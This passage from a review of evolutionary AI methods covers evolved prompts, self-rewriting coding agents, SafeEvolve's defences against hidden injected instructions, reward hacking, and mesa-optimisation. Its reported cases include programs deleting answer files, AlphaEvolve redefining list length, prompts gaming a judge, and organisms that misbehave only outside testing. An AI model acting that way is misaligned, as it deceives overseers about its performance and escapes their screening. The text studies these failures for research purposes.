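Other studies found different limits. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA made Qwen3 8B better at tic-tac-toe but much more repetitive. In 200 games against one opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6. The model still played far worse than a reference player, and the study concludes that closing the gap requires changing the weights. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA searched for a prompt that would make Qwen3 8B endorse people's actions in the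 same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 evaluations, it had found none better than the original.

Evolved prompts can also overfit. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that works on the command line. Its success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks used for the search. When the researchers added new tasks, the evolved agent solved 54.5% of the enlarged set, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. That gap is small enough to come from one or two failed attempts, and the researchers work for a company that makes a competing method. Better evidence of overfitting is that the prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, much of it lessons about particular tasks. After a second round of GEPA that included the new tasks, the agent solved 72.7% of the enlarged set, but the prompt had reached 195 lines.

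*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites another study in which GRPO did better than prompt search on some tasks but not others. It suggests separating what a method can express from how efficiently it searches and how informative its feedback is. GEPA's speed may come as much from its written feedback, which GRPO doesn't receive, as from evolving prompts.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

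A prompt is only one part of the harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved a coding agent's whole program, with the agent itself proposing the changes. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it.

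The first agent was a simple program built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few children, but any agent can be picked. The parent receives the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

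Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view and replace particular lines instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to pick the best one.

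Two comparisons support the design. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest version, one bad change could hold back all later ones. In the full version, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents.

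The scores may be somewhat inflated. The search picked its best agents by their results on these benchmarks, which favours lucky ones. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, the best agent scored 38.0%, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues used the "Verified" version, from which people had removed unsolvable tasks, but noted that models had probably seen SWE-bench in training. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that confirmed this for some problems. OpenAI also found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

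Earlier exposure to the fixes can't fully explain the improvement, because the first and last agents used the same model. Better tools might have helped the model reproduce fixes it had already seen, but the agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so at least some of the changes were generally useful. The changes also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

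Agents evolved this way can also raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the objective. This happened in one of the team's experiments and with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs.

The archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, but later systems change these parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), selects agents by the performance of their whole line of descent instead of their own scores. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, allows even the procedure for modifying agents to be modified.

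### Evolving safety skills along with the weights

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety by evolving a safety prompt and a collection of written skills. The goal is for agents to refuse harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files. One skill is to treat outside text as evidence rather than authority.

The method first runs the agent and sorts its failures by type. A proposer then edits one part of the harness, and the method tests the old and new versions on the same tasks. It accepts the edit only if the average reward rises by a set margin and the agent doesn't become less safe, less useful or more prone to errors. Over one run, the number of skills grew from 26 to 47. Many of the accepted edits dealt with ordinary competence, such as handling ambiguous booking numbers.

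The next step trains the model's weights. The model first imitates successful runs that used the evolved skills, then practises using those skills through reinforcement learning similar to GRPO. Its new behaviour provides evidence for further edits.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B. AgentDojo measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how often hidden instructions succeed. AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests, how often it refuses them and how well it does on harmless ones. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. MetaSecAlign and AgentAlign are existing methods for making agents safer.

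| Method | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentHarm: harmful score | AgentHarm: refusals | AgentHarm: harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.8 | 2.4 | 56.5 | 29.0 | 83.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.8 | 1.5 | 51.6 | 36.9 | 83.8 |
| DPO | 60.8 | 1.5 | 55.2 | 33.0 | 83.5 |
| GRPO | 30.9 | 1.8 | 63.8 | 25.1 | 85.3 |
| MetaSecAlign | 54.6 | 2.0 | 33.4 | 55.7 | 80.5 |
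| AgentAlign | 61.9 | 2.3 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 79.9 |
| Evolved skills, frozen weights | 65.0 | 0.9 | 16.8 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| SafeEvolve | 61.9 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 83.8 | 71.3 |

SafeEvolve was the safest method here, but it lowered the score on harmless AgentHarm tasks by almost 12 points. On AgentDyn, another test of hidden instructions, fewer attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign (2.8%) than against SafeEvolve (4.5%).

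The evolved skills alone achieved about 90% of the reduction in the harmful score. Training the weights as well made the agent a little safer but less useful. A second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, refused only 22.9% of harmful requests with evolved skills and frozen weights. Training its weights raised this to 71.9% and also made it more useful on ordinary tasks, while the harmful score hardly changed. Mao and colleagues therefore have a good case for combining the two methods, but the benefit depends on the model.

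The search selected the wording of the skills, but the researchers' rules determined which outcomes counted as safe. SafeEvolve therefore shows that evolution can improve how well an agent meets a human standard of safety, but not that selection can produce such a standard.

### What evolved text can and can't change

Researchers can read an evolved prompt, compare it with earlier versions and delete a bad instruction without touching the rest, which they can't do with billions of slightly altered weights. They can restore an old copy of the weights, but then they lose everything useful the model has learned since. If the weights have stayed frozen, removing the evolved text restores the original model. In SafeEvolve, deleting a skill may not undo its effect, because training on it may already have changed the weights.

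Wahi points out that someone who can read a prompt can't necessarily predict what it will do. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing GEPA's objective to search for prompts that lowered a model's accuracy without contradicting the task. One such prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to ordinary instructions. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

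This kind of search can change an agent's instructions, tools and workflow, and the shared rules of a group of agents. New code can give an agent abilities that its model lacks, such as exact arithmetic. But the model still has to understand the instructions and use the tools properly. When Mao and colleagues gave the skills evolved for Qwen3.5-4B to other models, the skills worked best on a model of about the same size. A model with 1.7 billion parameters became slightly better at resisting hidden instructions on AgentDojo, but it still completed almost none of the tasks on AgentDyn.

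## Do evolved systems pursue what the objective was meant to reward?

Evolved systems often pursue something other than what the objective was meant to reward. Since the 1990s, researchers have watched evolutionary search exploit flawed scores, both in simulated creatures and in computer programs. In one recent experiment, an evolution strategy avoided a flaw that GRPO exploited, but the experiment was small and the reason for the difference is uncertain. Even when the score has no flaws, an agent can do well on it while pursuing something that only happened to accompany high scores during training.

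### How a score goes wrong

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the objective instead of doing what it was meant to reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to the way a score reduces many things that people care about to one number. Very different behaviours can then get the same score. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer to a mathematical problem gives the same score to a valid derivation and an invented one with the same final answer. If the invented one is easier to produce, a search for high scores will tend to find it.

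Some scoring errors are harmless. A judge that adds the same bonus to every answer, as in an example from Wahi, still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do damage when they favour particular behaviours that the search can reach.

### Creatures that fall over and programs that delete the answers

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 accounts of surprises from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. They think the most common surprise is that the fitness function selected for something other than what the researcher intended.

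Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored each one on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall, rigid towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a tall body alone would earn nothing. This time evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on top of a long pole. Instead of jumping, it kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the lowest block high into the air. Its score was nearly ten times better than before.

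GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. In one experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the fitness function gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing, so other candidates got perfect scores too.

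Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with harmful mutations, without letting them also evolve to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

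Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

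The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested. Those that happened to stop copying themselves on certain inputs survived, and their descendants inherited the trait. Repeatedly screening evolved agents for bad behaviour is also a form of selection, and it can favour agents that misbehave only outside the screening.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that evolution can exploit many kinds of flaw, but not how often it does. It also doesn't compare evolution with gradient-based training. In all three cases, the search selected individual candidates. An evolution strategy instead moves toward parameters whose noisy copies do well on average, which might make some flaws harder to exploit.

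### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with GRPO by training a model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to give short answers. The reward for each answer was

R = −| length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer |,

with length measured in characters. There were only two training questions. One asked for 3 + 5, with the reference answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Its reference answer was "No", although the premises imply "yes", but this hardly mattered because the reward counted only characters.

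This reward does not check whether an answer is correct, or even whether it contains words. Any single symbol earns full marks on the first question. The experiment tests whether training pushes the model to exploit this flaw.

Both methods generated 30 answers to each question per update and ran for 1,000 updates. Qiu and colleagues ran every setting four times with different random seeds. With GRPO, they tried no KL penalty and ten penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1.0. With the evolution strategy, they used no penalty and tried three noise scales. They asked the trained models eight new questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sampled 20 answers to each. They rescaled the rewards so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off.

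The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85. Each cell gives the average and standard deviation across runs.

| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence from the original | Reward hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
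| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategy, noise 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategy, noise 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

GRPO sometimes produced models that answered with nonsensical symbols when the KL penalty was zero or very small. A larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy never produced such a model, even though its objective had no penalty for moving far from the original model. It also reached similar rewards with a lower KL divergence.

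Evolution's results also varied less between runs than GRPO's. The paper's headline figure is a standard deviation 15.5 times higher for GRPO, but this compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable evolution setting. Between the two settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is about five.

Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of these averages, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs without hacking, of which there were fewer than four. This may explain why GRPO appears to stay closest to the original model when it has no penalty for moving away.

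None of the models came close to the maximum reward. A score of 0.919 means missing the right length by about 160 characters on average, on questions that need only a word or a number. The models could still have gained much more reward by exploiting the flaw, so longer or stronger training might have led evolution to exploit it too. The experiment also used only one model and one very simple reward. It is good evidence that the two methods can respond differently to the same flaw, but weak evidence that evolution resists reward hacking in general.

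### Does a hacked solution have bad neighbours?

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that an evolution strategy optimises a whole neighbourhood of models, and a hacked model usually has few good neighbours. They didn't test this explanation, but it follows from the smoothing described earlier if the exploit is fragile enough.

Suppose honest short answers score 0.9, even after noise changes the weights a little. A hack scores 1.0, but drops to 0.5 whenever the noise breaks it. If the noise breaks the hack in nine copies out of ten, its average is 0.55, and honest answers win. If the noise breaks it in only one copy out of ten, its average is 0.95, and the hack wins. Averaging over neighbours protects only against fragile hacks. If the honest solution is more fragile than the hack, averaging shifts selection towards the hack.

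It isn't obvious which case applies to the nonsense symbols. A model that has learned to answer everything with one symbol might well keep doing so after a small change to its weights. A researcher could check by adding noise to the weights of GRPO models that hacked the reward and of models that didn't, then comparing how quickly their rewards fall.

Qiu and colleagues give a second explanation, which doesn't depend on neighbours. GRPO samples each token from the model's probabilities, so over many updates a very unlikely symbol will occasionally appear. If it earns a high reward, training makes it more likely. In the evolution strategy, each copy always picks its most probable token, so the symbol can appear only if noise in the weights makes it the most probable. Evolution would then rarely find exploits that the original model almost never produces, but this would not protect it against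 exploits that the model readily produces.

### Evolved programs and prompts

Reward hacking is common in evolutionary search over programs. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Each user supplied a problem, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve couldn't modify.

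The mathematicians found new results and published several papers. But Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve, describe reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, the system created a new type of list and redefined its "length". One user said they often found that an experiment that seemed to be going well "was cheating".

The developers had added a second AI agent that checked each experiment for known weaknesses before it started. This agent caught many common problems, but new hacks still appeared often. Users learned to run short trials, see what had gone wrong, correct the evaluation function and start again. The study relies mainly on interviews and messages, and doesn't give a rate of hacking that could be compared with the rate in reinforcement learning.

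The neighbourhood explanation doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve, which keeps individual programs and runs them exactly as written, so a cheating program can succeed even if every small change would break it. Its mutations also come from a language model that is good at coding, which makes elaborate exploits easier to write. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which also selects individual programs, had a similar problem in one experiment.

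Evolved prompts can exploit a flawed judge in subtler ways. Wahi describes a production system in which a judge assessed whether a model's explanations matched the expected reasoning. A change to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the model use vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at its intended task of identifying defects.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared evolved prompts with reinforcement learning more directly. They built 72 simulated environments with imperfect rules and counted how many of the known gaps each method found in the same number of attempts. Some environments used real regulations, some used invented ones, and others moved the invented rules to fictional worlds. Repeated sampling drew all its attempts at once from an unchanged model. Iterated prompting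 also used an unchanged model, but added rules after each round to close the gaps already found. A language model combined and mutated candidate prompts to produce the evolved ones.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Repeated sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
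| Evolved prompts | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Reinforcement learning found the most gaps in the real regulations, where about 91% of its strategies matched a known gap, compared with 79% for evolved prompts. A language model did the matching, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. On the invented rules, reinforcement learning and evolved prompts were about equal, and in the fictional worlds both evolved prompts and repeated sampling did better than reinforcement learning. So no method was consistently the most prone to exploiting bad rules. Liu and colleagues evolved text without changing the model's weights, so an evolution strategy that changes the weights might have behaved quite differently.

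In three of the environments, they also tried to stop reinforcement learning from finding gaps. Making the model's choice of tokens less random worked best, cutting the share of gaps found from 70% to 57%. This fits Qiu and colleagues' second explanation, since random choices help reinforcement learning to discover exploits. A KL penalty made little difference, although it had prevented nonsense in the conciseness experiment.

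A likely reason is that a string of symbols is very unlike the original model's answers, while a sensible-looking plan that exploits a rule may be quite close to them. Wahi uses a small calculation to show that hacking can increase even when the model changes little. Suppose a model gives three equally worthless answers with equal probability, and a flawed judge gives credit only for the second. If training shifts the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.28, but the overrated answer becomes less common. That answer becomes more common if the probabilities shift to about 33%, 40% and 27%, although the divergence is only 0.013.

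A low KL divergence does limit how much worse the problem can get. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, training can increase its average overestimate by at most

M · √(KL / 2).

If the errors span one point, a divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of at most 0.1. But this limit doesn't cover hacking that the original model already did, and it doesn't guarantee that the new behaviour is better.

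### Would evolution preserve a model's ethical safeguards?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned by an evolution strategy is less likely to lose the original model's ethical safeguards. They add that ethical behaviour may be easier to train this way, because evolution is less likely to overfit to particular examples. They infer both claims from evolution's apparent resistance to reward hacking, and their experiments didn't test either claim.

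A model can lose its safeguards because ignoring them earns more reward. Evolution would help with this if it really does resist reward hacking. But fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure, and the evidence suggests that evolution does more of this damage. In experiments by Hoy, Wang and Pan, evolution moved the weights much further than GRPO and did more harm to general knowledge. Abdi and colleagues found that it did more harm to common-sense reasoning. A reward for solving arithmetic puzzles doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses to help with a crime, so the same drift might weaken its refusals.

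Drift also might not cause such damage. Instruction-following improved slightly under evolution in one of those studies, so drift doesn't damage everything, and the evolved models in the conciseness experiment gave outputs fairly close to the original's. But Qiu and colleagues measured this closeness on harmless questions, such as how many days there are in a week. A model could answer those much as before and still respond differently to a dangerous request.

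A direct test would train copies of one model on an unrelated task with each method, stop them at the same reward, and compare how often they refuse harmful requests. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the SafeEvolve experiments, also includes harmless tasks, which would show whether a model had begun to refuse everything. The test should also continue after the models have learned the task, because evolution's random drift doesn't stop then.

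The claim about directly training ethical behaviour depends on what the reward gets wrong. Wang and colleagues list flattery and long-windedness among the common ways language models exploit rewards based on human preferences. Slightly altered copies of a flattering model would probably flatter too, so they would also score well, and an evolution strategy could move toward flattery just as GRPO would.

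### Goals that merely correlated with fitness

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal even if the score is exactly right.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that best meet an objective it contains. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent and genetic algorithms are optimisers, since they search for good parameters. A network they produce may also be an optimiser, for example if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the one it rates highest. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the method that trained it the base optimiser.

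If the network is an optimiser, there are two objectives. Training selects the parameters

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ].

In this formula, O_base is the training objective, such as fitness, and O_mesa is the network's own objective. The network selects the policy π_θ that scores best on O_mesa, and training selects the parameters θ whose policy scores best on O_base. O_mesa doesn't appear in the first part of the formula, so training can affect the network's objective only through the network's behaviour.

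An agent's behaviour is often consistent with more than one goal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second goal will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

More information in the environment doesn't always help. In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded when the lamp lights up. The delay makes it clear that the reward is for the light rather than the button press. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons both press the button as often as they can, so a method that selects agents by their behaviour can't distinguish them.

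Humans are the paper's real-life example of such a mismatch. Roughly speaking, natural selection favoured organisms that spread their genes. But most people care about food, company, sex and avoiding pain rather than how common their genes are. Those goals were correlated with survival and reproduction among our ancestors. When they conflict with spreading genes, people often follow their own goals, for instance by deciding not to have children.

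Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection might favour these substitute goals over the real one. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids the injury without that calculation. In a complicated environment, substitute goals save more calculation, and there are more of them for selection to find.

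They call the human case an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. It shows that selection on behaviour has at least once produced agents with goals other than the one selected for, but not that it usually does.

### Evolution selected genomes, not values

One reply is that the human case is a poor guide to machine learning, because evolution selected genomes and so shaped values only indirectly. A genome guides the growth of a brain with certain learning rules and innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sweet food, and a person's values then develop through years of experience. The next generation doesn't inherit these learned values through its genes. If someone learned to value something that was bad for their fitness, evolution couldn't correct that value. It could only change, over many generations, the brains and rewards from which values develop.

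Gradient-based training directly and repeatedly adjusts a network's weights while the network learns, so its closest biological counterpart would be the learning within one person's life. The counterpart of evolution would be the researcher's work in designing the network and its training. On this view, we wouldn't expect people to pursue genetic fitness, because nothing in their own learning rewarded it as such. The fact that they don't is therefore weak evidence about whether a network will come to pursue what its own training rewards.

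Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar difference as an "information funnel". Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's detailed structure only indirectly, while deep learning sets each weight. They use this to argue that evolution is under pressure to produce compact designs, and that a general ability to search for good plans can replace a long list of fixed responses. Evolution may therefore have been more likely than current deep learning to produce mesa-optimisers.

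The reply weakens the human case as evidence about neural networks, but it doesn't affect the red-door argument. If both goals earn the same reward in every training maze, direct control over the weights doesn't help, because the reward provides no basis for moving them toward one goal rather than the other.

### Which evolved agents resemble us?

An evolution strategy that works on a network's weights is more like gradient-based training than like natural selection. It changes the weights directly, and the agent usually doesn't learn anything during its evaluation. If the reply is right about agents trained by gradients, it also applies to these agents. They have the red-door problem too. Averaging over noisy copies doesn't solve it, since copies of a door-seeking agent and a red-seeking agent earn similar rewards unless the noise harms one agent's performance more than the other's.

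The human case is a better guide to agents that evolve a way of learning and then learn from experience. Selection acts on the agent's learning rule or inner reward, and what the agent ends up pursuing also depends on its experience.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune ran into this difficulty in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe. They evolved networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reassigned the objects at random in every generation, so evolution couldn't build in the answers. The best networks still used little of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do very well by treating each object as the opposite of the one it had just received. The researchers fixed the problem by shuffling the order.

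The score in that experiment rewarded the right thing, but the networks could earn it in the training environment by following a simpler rule. They had almost no internal neurons and surely weren't searching through plans, so they had no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. An agent can therefore fail in a new situation without having acquired the wrong goal. Whether or not it has acquired one, the practical remedy is to break the accidental pattern, with blue doors or shuffled food, and this works the same way for evolution and gradient-based training.

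When evolution changes only a prompt, any goals in the frozen model come from its earlier training. Selection can still add a substitute goal to the instructions, such as using words that a judge tends to score highly.

A gap between fitness and an agent's goals isn't always bad for moral behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues count community among the things that humans care about in place of genetic fitness. Someone who helps a friend usually isn't calculating how it will affect their number of descendants, and most people would think less of the help if they were. But the substitute goals that selection produces depend on what increased fitness in the environment where the agents evolved. If cheating increased fitness there, selection could just as well favour agents that value what they gain by it.

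## When do simple evolved agents cooperate, punish or deceive?

Simple evolved agents help others at a cost to themselves when the help goes mostly to agents with the same inherited traits, when it benefits the helper later, or when selection acts on whole groups. Otherwise selection removes the helpers. In experiments, very similar simulated robots evolved either to guide each other to food or to mislead each other about it, depending on which robots shared a colony and how the researchers chose the parents. Punishment can also protect cooperation, but the best-known model of this turned out to be fragile.

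### Why costly help dies out

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3. If both agents help, each ends up with 2 points, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. Whatever its partner does, an agent scores 1 point more by refusing to help. This is a social dilemma, which *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) describes as a situation where every individual does better by defecting, yet everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

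When agents meet only once, in random pairs, and a share p of the population always helps, a helper scores 3p − 1 on average and a non-helper scores 3p. If 90% are helpers, the scores are 1.7 and 2.7. The gap is one point at every value of p, so helpers leave fewer copies than non-helpers in every generation until no helpers remain. As they disappear, the population's average score falls from 1.8 to 0. Selection doesn't prevent this because the number of copies an agent leaves depends only on how its score compares with other agents' scores.

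Working together doesn't always put an agent's interests in conflict with the group's. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* separates cooperation, which raises the fitness of both parties, from altruism, which lowers the fitness of the helper. In one experiment it describes, groups of ten small robots pushed tokens to a wall. A robot could push a small token alone and earn a point for itself. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned a point for everyone in the group.

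The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes robots that evolved to work together to push large tokens when the arena held only large ones. When it also held small tokens, unrelated robots evolved to push those, while related robots pushed the large ones at the expense of their own scores.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 why relatedness makes this difference. His rule states that selection favours a helping trait if

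rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness here means how much more likely than average the two are to share the same inherited traits.

In the example above, b is 3 and c is 1, so helping spreads when r is more than one third. If r is 0.5, rb is 1.5, which is more than c, so helping spreads, but if r is 0.25, rb is only 0.75 and helping dies out.

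The rule follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose each agent's partner is a copy of itself with probability r, and a random member of the population otherwise. A helper receives help from every copy it meets, so it scores 3r + 3(1 − r)p − 1 on average. A non-helper's copies never help, so it scores 3(1 − r)p. The difference is 3r − 1, however common helpers are.

The copy doesn't have to be a relative in the everyday sense. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the most general form of the rule covers every case of natural selection, including "greenbeard" traits, whose carriers recognise and favour one another without being kin. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much such an abstract rule explains. But it implies that someone designing a population of agents can make helping advantageous by changing which agents meet, without changing the agents themselves.

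### Robots that could share their food

Hamilton's rule is hard to test quantitatively because biologists can rarely measure b and c in real animals. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set both values in a simulation of small wheeled robots.

Each group of eight robots had eight food items to push to a white wall. A neural network with 33 evolved weights controlled each robot. Two of the network's outputs set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or split it equally among the other seven. A robot's fitness counted only the rewards it kept and its share of what others gave away.

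The researchers varied relatedness by cloning. In a group with one robot of one type and seven clones of another, two robots picked at random are identical 75% of the time, so relatedness (r) is about 0.75. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times. Every run had 200 groups and lasted 500 generations.

The robots began with random weights and gave away about half their items. Sharing then rose to a high level when r was greater than c/b and fell close to zero when r was smaller, as the rule predicts. When r equalled c/b, selection favoured neither more sharing nor less. Average sharing stayed near one half, but separate populations drifted to very different levels.

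At the lowest c/b ratio, 0.01, the others gained about a hundred times as much from a shared item as the giver lost by giving it away. Groups with a relatedness of 0.25 or more then shared nearly everything, but unrelated robots still shared almost nothing.

A robot with the sharing trait tended to have neighbours that had it too, so none of this required the robots to recognise their clones. The robots all looked alike, started in random positions and couldn't remember past encounters.

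The rule also held under conditions that many derivations exclude by assuming that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently. In two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, over 40% of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and nearly 60% had effects that depended on another gene. But the experiment kept one simplifying assumption, that the benefits of shared items added up no matter how many other robots were sharing. In nature, the value of help often depends on what others are doing, which makes b and c much harder to determine.

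### Meeting again, and being known

Unrelated agents can still gain from helping if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each meeting, the same two agents meet again with probability w, and that some agents help until a partner refuses. Two such agents each gain 2 points per meeting, for an average of 1/(1 − w) meetings. An agent that always refuses gets 3 points from one of them at their first meeting and nothing after that. Helping therefore does better if 2/(1 − w) > 3, or w > 1/3. In general, helping does better if wb > c, where the chance of another meeting replaces relatedness.

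This protects cooperation once it is common but may not get cooperation started. A single conditional helper among agents that always refuse to help loses a point to every new partner and gains nothing in return.

Reputation can also sustain cooperation between agents that never meet twice. Suppose agents help unless they know that a partner has refused others, and let q be the chance that they know. A helper earns 3 − 1 = 2 points per round, while a refuser earns 3 points only when its partner doesn't know about its refusals, or 3(1 − q) on average. Helping earns more if q is greater than one third, or in general if qb > c. This assumes that reputations are accurate and that agents keep their own good reputation when they turn away a known refuser.

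Both arrangements need agents that can decide whether to help based on what happened before. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* began with robots that had no memory and so could not reciprocate. In ten simulations with random, unrelated partners, the robots evolved to forage efficiently but hardly ever helped. They helped less than they would have by chance with an invisible partner, so they were actively avoiding helping. Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved high rates of helping.

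### Selection between groups

Researchers can also change how they choose parents. In one example, two colonies have ten agents each, with eight helpers in the first and two in the second. Each helper gives up 1 point to provide 3 points, which the other nine members of its colony split equally. In the first colony, helpers score 1.33 and non-helpers 2.67. In the second, helpers score −0.67 and non-helpers 0.67.

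Non-helpers score higher than helpers within each colony, so if the two highest-scoring agents become the parents, both are non-helpers. But colonies with many helpers score higher on average than colonies with few, so if the whole colony with the higher average becomes the parents, eight out of ten are helpers. Selection between groups therefore favours helping only as long as colonies differ in how many helpers they have.

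*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) tested relatedness and group selection together, using communication as the form of help. Ten simulated robots searched an arena with one food source and one poison source. Both sources shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only on arrival, from the colour of the paper underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for every twentieth of a second at the poison.

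The robots could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food at once, so a robot that drew others there risked being pushed away from it.

Each population had 100 colonies of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the best 200 robots overall or the robots from the best 20 colonies. The researchers ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations, along with control runs in which the blue lights didn't work.

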